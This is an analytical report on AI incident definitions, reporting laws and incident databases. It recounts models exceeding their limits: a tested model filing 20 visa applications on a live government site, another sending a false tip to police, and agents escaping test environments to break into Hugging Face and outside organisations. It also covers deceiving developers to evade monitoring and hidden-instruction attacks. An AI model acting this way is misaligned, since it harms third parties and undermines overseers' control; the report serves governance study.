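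Common thresholds could also keep developers from racing to weaken their own. A developer that measures risk against a competitor's model can accept more risk whenever the competitor releases a more dangerous one. In the example, if the competitor's success rate rose from 40% to 55%, the third developer's model could reach 70% without added safeguards. If regulators set a limit of 25% for everyone, a competitor's release wouldn't change it. The Code counters such a race by requiring frameworks to be state of the art, but SB 53 has no equivalent minimum.

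The case against common thresholds is that nobody yet knows where to put them. Aviation regulators can check their estimates against long records of flights and failures, but AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes and no agreed method for turning a test score into the probability of an attack. A threshold set too high could make a dangerous model look acceptable, while one set too low could block useful medical research, which the Code is also meant to protect.

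A computing threshold can be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. The 10²⁶ figure dates from a 2023 executive order, and most of the state bills still use it. But DeepSeek reportedly built its R1 model for only about $6 million, although CSIS notes that the full cost of the work behind it seems to have been much higher. California's governor warned when he vetoed SB 1047 that rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

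Regulators can revise a numerical threshold, though not always quickly. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Office can act sooner by designating a model below the computing threshold. Neither power stops companies from adjusting their behaviour to stay just outside a category, a problem that Ziosi and colleagues raise about classification rules in general.

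These objections apply much more to a common limit than to a common baseline. Regulators don't need to know the probability of a biological attack to require every developer to compare its model with search engines alone. In the example, that requirement would have led all three developers to add safeguards without any change to their 15-point limit.

A shared format would help too. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, has published a template for safety frameworks, with sample wording and blanks for developers to fill in. The template is based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53. METR doesn't claim that following it would make the risks acceptable, and two developers could fill in the blanks with very different limits.

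## What happens when one event falls under several definitions of an incident?

Frontier developers must also report certain incidents to the authorities, and suppliers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to do the same. But governments define "incident" differently, so a company may have to report an event to one authority and not to another.

In 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 visa applications on a live US government website. This was probably an incident under the definition that three US agencies published that October, but probably not under the EU, California and New York definitions.

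### What each definition covers

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

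Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to national authorities. A deployer such as the hospital must inform the provider and the authorities if it identifies one. Developers of models with systemic risk report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for these reports, including one for serious cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) doesn't mention.

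California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, turns into actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

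New York's RAISE Act follows California's definition closely but gives developers less time to report.

In 2024, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an "AI incident" in a similar way to the EU's serious incident, except that the harm doesn't have to be serious. It defined an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The newest definitions are in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. In a "control incident", one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its measures for human oversight. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and the actions don't have to affect anyone outside the company. An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker caused it, for example by hiding instructions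 in a web page. A "control near miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

| Definition | Must harm have happened? | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident, high-risk systems | Yes, counting a breach of rights as harm | Provider to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
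| EU serious incident, models with systemic risk | Usually | Developer to the AI Office | Under the Code, as above, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's critical safety incident | Yes, unless the model deceived its developer | Frontier developer to the state's emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's equivalent | As in California | Frontier developer to the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |
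| OECD incident | Yes | No duty to report | None |
| OECD hazard | No | No duty to report | None |
| US control incident or near miss | No | Organisations that train, test or use advanced agents, to affected parties, the government and the public | No legal deadline |

### Twenty visa applications

Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed one incomplete application in May and 19 in August. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, quote an official who said that the department processed none of the applications and that nobody had compromised its systems.

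The results below are interpretations of the texts, not rulings by any authority. New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027, and the US guidance came out after the event, so applying either one to the event is hypothetical.

| Definition | Does the visa case count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident | Probably not | None of the listed harms followed |
| California's and New York's critical safety incident | Probably not | Nobody was hurt, and the model didn't deceive its developer, as far as anyone has reported |
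| OECD incident | Probably not | No clear harm |
| OECD hazard | Probably | A false application could plausibly have harmed someone |
| US control incident | Probably | The model left the practice task and nobody told it to |

The EU result might have been different if the forms had contained a real European's personal details, because using them could breach data protection law. In California and New York, an event that causes no harm counts as an incident only if a model deceives its own developer. A false form deceives the State Department instead, and it would be hard to argue that 20 incomplete applications show a higher risk of catastrophe.

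It is unclear what counts as "significant" in the US definition. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among four categories of behaviour with "minimal real-world impact". The company considers all four much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier. The White House's task force on AI, however, described the same disclosures as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The agencies accept that some control incidents are more severe than others, but they leave a common method for scoring severity to future work. An operator could therefore decide that a similar case was too minor to count.

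The State Department might also have grounds to record a cybersecurity incident. NIST, NSA and CISA say that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. But the older US definition of a cybersecurity incident, which they quote, includes violations of law and of acceptable-use policies. If the false applications violated a law or such a policy, they could qualify even without an intrusion.

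The task force's demand is broader than any of these definitions. On 9 October it announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", and called this "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement didn't make clear how the government would enforce this or penalise companies that didn't comply. It didn't define "incident" either, so a company trying to comply would have to guess which minor events to report. According to Hoefer, the task force has since asked a defence official to design a reporting process.

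Whether a report is late depends on when the deadline starts to run. Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. If it found them on 25 September, for example, its report took 13 days, which would meet California's deadline but miss New York's by ten days. In another case, one of its models sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the delay. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a shorter deadline running from discovery would have made little difference.

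### Two events with the opposite result

The pattern would be almost reversed if the hospital's assistant treated a message about chest pain as routine and the patient died as a result. In another case, a criminal might hide instructions in a document to trick the bank's assistant into revealing customers' account details.

| Definition | Visa applications | Missed emergency | Leaked account details |
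|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident | Probably not | Yes | Possibly, as a breach of data protection law |
| California's critical safety incident | Probably not | No | No |
| OECD | Hazard | Incident | Incident |
| US control incident | Probably | No, because the assistant made a mistake within its task | No, because an attacker caused it |

A regulator that collected reports only of control incidents would hear about the visa forms but not the death. California wouldn't receive reports of any of the three. The EU's definition covers the death, but Article 73 would require a report only if the hospital's assistant were a high-risk system. The bank's assistant isn't high-risk as long as it only explains products, so Article 73 wouldn't require its provider to report the leak, although data protection law has its own rules for reporting leaks.

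Each of these answers makes some sense. The US agencies wrote their guidance mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, and a missed message about chest pain needs a different remedy from an agent that leaves its test environment. Problems arise when people treat one of these collections as a complete record of what has gone wrong with AI.

### Does EU law cover tests before release?

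An event can meet the EU's definition of an incident and still fall outside the AI Act, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The legal dispute over agents that escape from tests depends partly on this exemption.

The attacks were more serious than the visa forms. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, both companies volunteered documents about the attacks, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December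 that a decision on opening formal cases could slip into January.

A developer could argue that a model in an internal test is still in development, whatever it does when it escapes. The Commission could reply that Article 2(8) doesn't exempt "testing in real world conditions", and that running on another company's servers meets that description. But the Act describes such testing as something a provider does to collect data on how a system performs its intended purpose, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that well.

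The Commission would have a stronger case if the developer had already released the model it was testing, because the exemption covers only work before release. The Commission could also rely on the Code's provisions on pre-release risks.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office. Other developers have had similar incidents. Google announced in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that such cases have led legal experts to question how far the EU's powers extend.

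Even if this argument succeeded, the visa applications would not count as a serious incident, because they involved none of the listed harms. Its success would matter much more for the Hugging Face attack, since the Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

### Testing a set of criteria on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined how well rules for reporting incidents detect the events they should. They compared AI laws with rules from other fields and started with 27 features that a rule might consider, such as intent, duration and the number of people affected. They reduced these to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

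| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI contribute to the event, and how confident is the assessor? |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military uses? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leave the developer, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the event share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, assess them together |
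| 5. Harm | What kind of harm happened, and was it severe or catastrophic (Level 4 or 5 on a five-point scale)? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries to cooperate? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share? |

There are three possible results. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate their response, "alert" means sharing information or offering help is enough, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. An event that meets the third criterion goes straight to "escalate" even if nobody has been harmed. Other events usually have to be severe and spread across borders to be escalated.

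The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking what evidence was available at each stage and whether changing a detail would alter the result. Five cases escalated, two produced alerts and three were discards:

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's coding tool to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexual images of people without their consent, including children | Escalate |
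| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm, including some deaths | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence spread fake news made with generative AI | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted propaganda where AI developers would collect it as training data | Escalate |
| An exposed database on an agent platform revealed about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
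| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard: no confirmed AI involvement |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard: outside the scope |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard: AI didn't cause the event |

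The framework worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as the spying campaign. The order of the questions also matters. The ricin plot was potentially a near miss, but the assessors discarded it at the first step, so they never reached the criterion for near misses.

The exercise is useful, but the tally of five, two and three is not an accuracy score, because Gomez and colleagues designed the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results themselves. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They tested only their own framework, and their criticisms of the EU and California laws come from comparing the legal texts with the ten cases.

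Two of the five escalations are especially debatable. The Grok images and the psychological harm each scored only Level 3 in several categories of harm, and the severity scale has no rule for combining categories. The researchers grouped the related events and judged the total severe enough to escalate. A stricter assessor could have escalated only three cases.

The visa applications would also be hard to classify here. If "loss of developer control" includes an agent that files a form on the wrong website, the case should be escalated immediately. But the researchers rated the coding agent's attack on a maintainer as only an alert, and that case seems at least as serious, so the visa case would probably be an alert too.

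### Four reasons why incidents go undetected

The researchers identify four patterns in current rules that could hide incidents.

Most of the EU and California reporting triggers apply only after harm has happened. But a developer may see a model give someone instructions for a biological weapon without ever learning what that person did next. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. The World Health Organization uses a similar rule for diseases such as smallpox.

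At the peak, people used Grok to make about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, a rate of roughly 160,000 a day. The researchers estimate that one image judged alone might score 2 or 3 for severity, while the whole pattern would reach 4 or 5. California's single-incident definition has no rule for adding up related events, but EU financial regulation requires banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

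A developer can't easily tell from its logs whether a chatbot has breached a fundamental-rights obligation, or whether someone's distress amounts to "serious harm" to their health. California's thresholds for casualties and property damage are much clearer, but they exclude a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users without meeting either threshold.

Some harms continue at a low level in a large population, without a clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated, for example, that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule triggered by any ongoing harm would apply all the time, while one that requires a distinct incident might never apply.

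For these continuing harms, the researchers suggest reporting an abnormal change instead. The hospital's assistant misses about 50 emergencies a year, or four a month, so the hospital could report any month with ten or more misses. At the usual error rate, that would happen by chance in about one month in 100, but if the rate doubled, it would happen in about one in three.

That rule would work only if someone checked for missed emergencies and the baseline were acceptable. Fifty missed emergencies a year could be intolerable even if the number never rises. Developers also don't yet agree on what to count.

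### Which failures would a common definition fix?

A common definition would help most where companies measure similar harms in different ways. OpenAI counts users who show risk factors for certain mental health emergencies. Anthropic looked for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations and found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000, although the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The categories overlap, but nobody can add the figures or use them to tell which chatbot does more harm.

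A common definition would also settle some arguments about the visa case, if governments agreed on whether an uninstructed action counts when nobody gets hurt. But it would not necessarily lead to more reporting. California and New York now have nearly the same definition, and the breach affecting 10,000 people could fall outside both. If every other government copied them, that kind of breach could fall outside the definition everywhere.

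| Failure | Main cause | Would a common definition fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for psychological harm can't be combined | Conflicting categories | Largely, if both companies also measured it in the same way |
| The visa case counts in one US document but not in state law | Different triggers | Yes, but governments would have to choose which trigger to drop |
| Moderate harm to 10,000 people goes unreported | High thresholds | Only if the common threshold were lower |
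| Anthropic took months to notice the visa applications | Missing data | No |
| Nobody knows whether AI helped with the alleged ricin plot | Missing data | No |
| A company sees a danger but would rather not report it | Weak incentives | No |

Better data would sometimes come from sources other than developers. Gomez and colleagues point out that investigators found the Russian influence campaign through national intelligence, journalism and independent audits. AI companies' records would not have revealed the pattern, even if every company had shared them.

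Incentives are a problem partly because developers usually see a hazard first and have the least reason to disclose it. Hoefer adds that a candid report can help prevent the next incident, but it can also help someone sue the company, because it shows what engineers knew and when. According to Hoefer, the think tank GovAI recommends extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, honest reports. Without such encouragement, a wider definition could backfire, because a company might investigate less to avoid finding something it would have to disclose.

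The US government's plans reflect several of these problems. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people. The report covers attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, a much wider range than control incidents. NIST plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, and to work on monitoring, evidence and information sharing. It also wants to clarify what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. Agreeing on what to call incidents would help organizations share information, but they would still have to gather the evidence.

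### Why definitions might differ on purpose

A legal reporting duty backed by fines needs a trigger that companies can recognise, and preferably one that doesn't produce thousands of trivial reports. Engineers who want to prevent accidents need to hear about the trivial cases too. If a developer had 1,000 near misses a year and each legal report took 20 hours, reporting them all would take 20,000 hours, the work of about 11 full-time employees. A half-hour form would take 500 hours in total and might still show which safeguards keep failing.

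The cause of an event also matters more for some purposes than others. When the bank's assistant leaks account details, the bank's engineers need to know whether an attacker tricked it or it acted without instructions, because the remedies differ. The affected customers need to know about the leak in either case. There is good reason, then, for the US agencies to separate the two cases and for a data protection regulator to treat both as leaks.

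The case for varying definitions by sector is less clear. Gomez and colleagues considered making the affected sector one of their criteria but decided against it, because severe harm requires the same international response wherever it occurs. They do want severity scores to reflect who is affected. For example, a chatbot that reinforces a delusion is more dangerous to someone with psychosis. The hospital and the bank could therefore use the same definition but score similar conversations differently.

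A developer dealing with an escaped agent might have to apply the EU, California, New York and federal definitions of an incident within a few days, while still trying to find out what happened. The public may also misunderstand the results, since a company could truthfully report no serious incidents in Europe and a dozen control incidents in the United States. Distinct names reduce this confusion. Readers can see from the term "control incident" that the category is narrower than everything that goes wrong with AI, which they can't see from the White House's undefined "incident".

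Some differences between reporting deadlines have no obvious purpose. For example, a developer has 15 days to tell California about an event but only 72 hours to tell New York about the same one. California's own two deadlines do make sense together. It allows 24 hours when danger is imminent, because the police need to know quickly, and 15 days in other cases, because an investigation takes time.

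## Can incident records from different sources be combined?

Legal definitions determine what companies must report to the authorities, but most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from open databases. Researchers can combine these databases to find events that one of them missed, but they can't simply add up the totals, because the databases count different things and often record the same event.

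### What each database counts

| Database | Where its records come from | What one entry represents | Who checks or labels entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Articles, court filings and other documents that people submit | An event, or a linked series of events, in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did | Human editors |
| OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News articles from a commercial service | A group of articles about one incident or hazard | Language models |
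| AIAAIC Repository | Submissions from anyone | An incident or controversy involving AI, algorithms or automation | Reviewers, before publication |
| MIT's AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database | An incident from that database | A language model |

The AI Incident Database separates incidents from reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines a report as a source document, such as a newspaper article. If a second newspaper covers the same event, or a victim sues, editors attach the new document to the existing incident. They also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

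The database includes near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it would include a case where a bank employee stops a customer from paying a voice-cloning scammer. It usually wouldn't include a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down, although a factory might well record that as a near miss.

The OECD monitor is much more automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. They also summarize the event and rate its severity, using three articles from different outlets. Articles published more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry, so coverage of a lawsuit a year later could appear as a new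 incident.

AIAAIC has a wider scope than the AI Incident Database. It has an entry on how Adobe trained its Firefly model, whereas the AI Incident Database's editors don't count an event merely because a company collected training data. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the two databases' fields and found that the databases structure their data differently. In May 2024, AIAAIC had 905 incidents and the AI Incident Database had 657.

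MIT's tracker adds labels but no new events. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker classifies 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. If the tracker and the database both show a rise in deepfake scams, that counts as only one piece of evidence.

### When totals point in opposite directions

Suppose one source counts events and another counts news reports about the same events:

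| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A: events | 10 | 12 | Up 20% |
| Source B: news reports | 300 | 200 | Down 33% |
| Both added together | 310 | 212 | Down 32% |

Both sources could be right. The number of events rose, while the average number of reports per event fell from 30 to about 17. The combined total is meaningless and falls only because source B has larger numbers. If source B also recorded which event each report described, a researcher could group its 200 reports by event and compare the number of groups with source A's 12 events.

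Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, put one question to two real databases. They looked for cases in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The table shows what they found, including what remains after removing duplicates and general articles about the problem:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
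|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, all matches | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases only | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor, all matches | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases only | 1 | 3 |

Before this cleaning, the OECD monitor had far more matches than the AI Incident Database and a much steeper rise. Afterwards it had half as many cases, and both sources showed cases tripling. The OECD monitor was much larger at the time, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The numbers of matching cases are too small to establish a trend, but they show that the larger database doesn't necessarily cover more events.

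A correct count of events doesn't show how many people were harmed. One of the 2025 entries in the AI Incident Database is based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Mengesha and colleagues' software put the number of harms in the 12 matches at between 10,014 and 110,025, mainly because of that entry and one other.

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found an even larger gap when searching for incidents that affected workers. The OECD monitor had 600 incidents, with 6,744 news reports, and the AI Incident Database had 57. But the OECD search covered only the United States from January 2023 to August 2024 and included future threats, while the AI Incident Database search covered all dates and left out speculative harms. The OECD monitor also had a label for affected workers, whereas in the AI Incident Database Ledford had to search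 for words such as "hiring" and read the results.

Neither study matched the two databases' records one by one, so neither measured their overlap. Mengesha and colleagues think their sources probably overlap substantially. Measuring the overlap would help researchers estimate how many events are missing from both databases. Suppose one database has 100 events, another has 80, and 40 appear in both. The first contains half of the second's events. If the two sets of records are collected independently, the first probably contains about half of all events, which would make the total about 200 and leave about 60 in neither database.

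Epidemiologists use this method to estimate how many cases of a disease they have missed. For AI incidents, the estimate would probably be too low because both databases depend heavily on the news. They are likely to include the same events that made headlines, and both may omit the hospital's missed emergencies.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* partly avoids the problem of changing totals by tracking each theme's share of coverage. But a theme's share can fall even when the underlying problem hasn't improved. If privacy stories stay at 20 a year while deepfake stories rise from 20 to 80, privacy's share of the combined total falls from 50% to 20%.

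### Do people label the same incident in the same way?

Researchers who want to compare types of incident also need consistent labels. They often measure agreement between labellers with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for matches that happen by chance. If two people agree on 70% of incidents and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

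For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently labelled ten incidents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) tested agreement on how organisations and governments responded to incidents. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people labelled five AI security incidents, and the researchers measured the share of labels the three had in common.

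| Study | What people labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Severity of harm | Kappa of 0.31, with partial credit for close ratings |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Risk level under the EU AI Act | Kappa of 0.56, with the same partial credit |
| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* | Responses to incidents | Kappa of 0.76 overall, but 0.17 for one category |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Security incidents | 71% of labels in common, on average |

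The last figure isn't comparable with the others because it isn't adjusted for chance. The MIT figures come from only ten incidents, so one or two different answers could change them noticeably.

Some kinds of label seem harder to agree on than others. In the security study, the coders disagreed most about harm, and two of them had much less background in the subject than the third. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, researchers double-checked 150 and found acceptable agreement on the type of harm but only moderate agreement on how the AI had failed. Two people may agree that a chatbot caused psychological harm but disagree about how severe it was or what went wrong.

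Using one language model for every record would remove differences between human labellers, but the model may rate the same record differently from one run to the next. When the MIT team ran each model three times, Claude Opus 4.6 gave consistent ratings 94% of the time and Haiku 4.5 only 69%. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models matched the experts' ratings less often than chance would predict. After the team clarified the instructions, Opus 4.6's ratings matched the experts' joint answers at least as well as the experts' individual ratings had matched each other.

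However, the team tested the instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to improve them. The experts also barely agreed with each other on severity, so matching them there isn't much of an achievement. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* suggests using language models to relabel incompatible datasets. Relabeling could give two databases the same categories, but it can't recover a date or a cause that nobody recorded.

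### The OECD's common reporting framework

A common form could collect the same facts from the start. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) proposes one with 29 criteria in eight groups. The seven mandatory criteria include a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity, and the connection between the AI system and the event. Other criteria include the economic context and the system's tasks.

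"Mandatory" here means that a report following the framework must include the information. Nobody has to use the framework itself, which the OECD lists as non-binding in *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*. If the hospital and the bank both completed the seven fields, a researcher could find every incident in which AI contributed to physical harm. But the severity rating would still depend on who filled in the report.

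*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the OECD framework with the European Commission's report templates and a proposal from CSET. The forms agree on the main types of harm but differ in their questions about causes. The Commission mostly leaves causes for a final report. The OECD asks early on whether AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether people relied on it too much or misused it. CSET asks for more technical documents about the system.

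Even fields with the same name may not match. The Commission asks for an incident's end date without defining it. If the hospital fixed its assistant in March but a patient's injury lasted until June, either month could be correct.

The OECD itself uses criteria from the framework to label incidents in its monitor and is developing a form for public submissions. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that the framework also prompted work on incident standards at ISO and at ETSI, a European standards body.

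Governments show less sign of adopting the criteria. In mid-2025, JD Supra's *AI Watch* said it was not yet clear whether they would, and the European Commission has written its own templates. In the United States, a bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define terms such as "hazard" and "safety incident" and prepare for federal reporting, but McGregor expects the details to be politically difficult.

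### What other industries share

Older industries have made different things common:

| Industry | What organisations share | What they still decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Names for types of occurrence, such as a plane leaving the runway | Which precautions suit their routes and aircraft |
| Medicines | Codes for side effects | Whether a drug is suitable for a particular patient |
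| Software security | A number for each known vulnerability | How urgently to fix it |
| Banking, under the Basel rules | Seven broad types of operational loss, such as external fraud | More detailed categories and internal limits |
| Finance in the EU, under DORA | Thresholds for reporting major computer incidents | How to prevent and repair failures |

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, bases its accident and incident reporting system on a shared set of definitions, as its *Taxonomy* page explains.

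The Basel categories, which international banking supervisors devised, let banks compare and pool data on losses from fraud, mistakes and system failures. But they follow the organisational definition of risk and classify only the bank's own losses, so compulsive trading that harmed customers but cost the bank nothing wouldn't appear in the data.

DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied since January 2025. A failure that affects critical services can count as major if it crosses two of several thresholds, one of which is more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 10% of those who use the service. A bank with 5,000 clients using a service would cross this threshold if a failure affected 501 of them, so a common threshold can still take account of an organisation's size. But DORA concerns failures of computer systems, so it probably wouldn't cover an AI assistant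 that worked as designed but gave poor advice.

Software vulnerabilities have had common identifiers since 1999. Before that, security tools used different names for the same flaw, so someone with two tools couldn't easily tell whether two warnings were about the same problem. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, started a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE. Each flaw on the list has a number, such as CVE-2021-44228 for a serious flaw in the widely used Log4j software, so suppliers, researchers and customers can be sure they mean the same flaw.

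A CVE number identifies a weakness. It doesn't record how many organisations criminals have attacked or how much damage they did, and undisclosed flaws have no number. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes an AI Vulnerability Database inspired by CVE.

If the hospital and the bank could both record a fault in their shared model under the same reference number, they would be much more likely to discover the common cause. This would work best for specific flaws, such as a way around a safety filter. It is harder to give a useful number to a general tendency to invent facts, which every language model has to some degree.

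Drug regulators solved a similar problem with a shared dictionary called MedDRA. Regulators and companies in Europe, the United States and Japan had used different terms for side effects, and translating between them could lose detail. In the 1990s an international group of regulators and drug companies developed MedDRA from a dictionary that the British regulator used. If one patient reports "feeling sick" and another reports "nausea", staff can now give both the same code.

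Drug regulators can pool reports of suspected side effects from many countries and look for unusual patterns. Suppose liver failure makes up 2% of the reports about one drug and 0.2% of those about all other drugs. The tenfold difference is a reason to investigate, even if nobody knows how many people took the drug. Researchers could compare reports about AI models in the same way.

The method has weaknesses that a better dictionary can't fix. Many patients and doctors never report side effects, and a news story about one drug can cause a surge in reports. A report also doesn't prove that the drug caused the side effect. CSET found that voluntary reporting in US health care left incidents unreported and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. It recommends a standard set of information for all AI incidents, with additions for each sector.

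### Who collects the reports?

A shared form is of little use if people are afraid to fill it in. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) examined reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and health care, and found that eight had reporting systems besides independent databases.

Few of the systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the two aims require different designs. A pilot is more likely to admit a mistake if the report can't lead to a fine. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, therefore has NASA run one of its voluntary reporting systems. NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can guarantee reporters anonymity.

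Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with strong reporting systems, so their study is a good source of designs, but it can't show how often such systems fail.

Incident records from different sources can be combined if someone matches the reports that describe the same incident. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife, which estimated that the FAA received reports of 91% of them. Most came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. Matching the duplicates kept collisions from being counted more than once and made the records more complete.

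AI has nothing as thorough yet. Most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society rather than from the companies with the best information. McGregor attributes this partly to the fear of lawsuits described earlier, and recommends that governments start with security incidents, where companies and agencies are already used to sharing information.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange between companies, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a particular event. Incident response means containing the damage and repairing the system.

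If criminals find a new way to trick the bank's assistant, for example, the developer might warn other developers about the method, help the bank block it, and file a formal report if an attack meets a legal definition. These activities produce different records. The warning might not mention any victim, and the formal report might leave out technical details that other developers need.

The Forum also argues that mandatory reporting should have a narrow scope, and that information sharing shouldn't trigger a duty to report. Its members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would have to comply with any wider duty, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But Gailmard, Spence and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They would start by requiring reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and keep reporting of less serious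 events voluntary, to avoid a flood of poor data.

### How far does the comparison with aviation hold?

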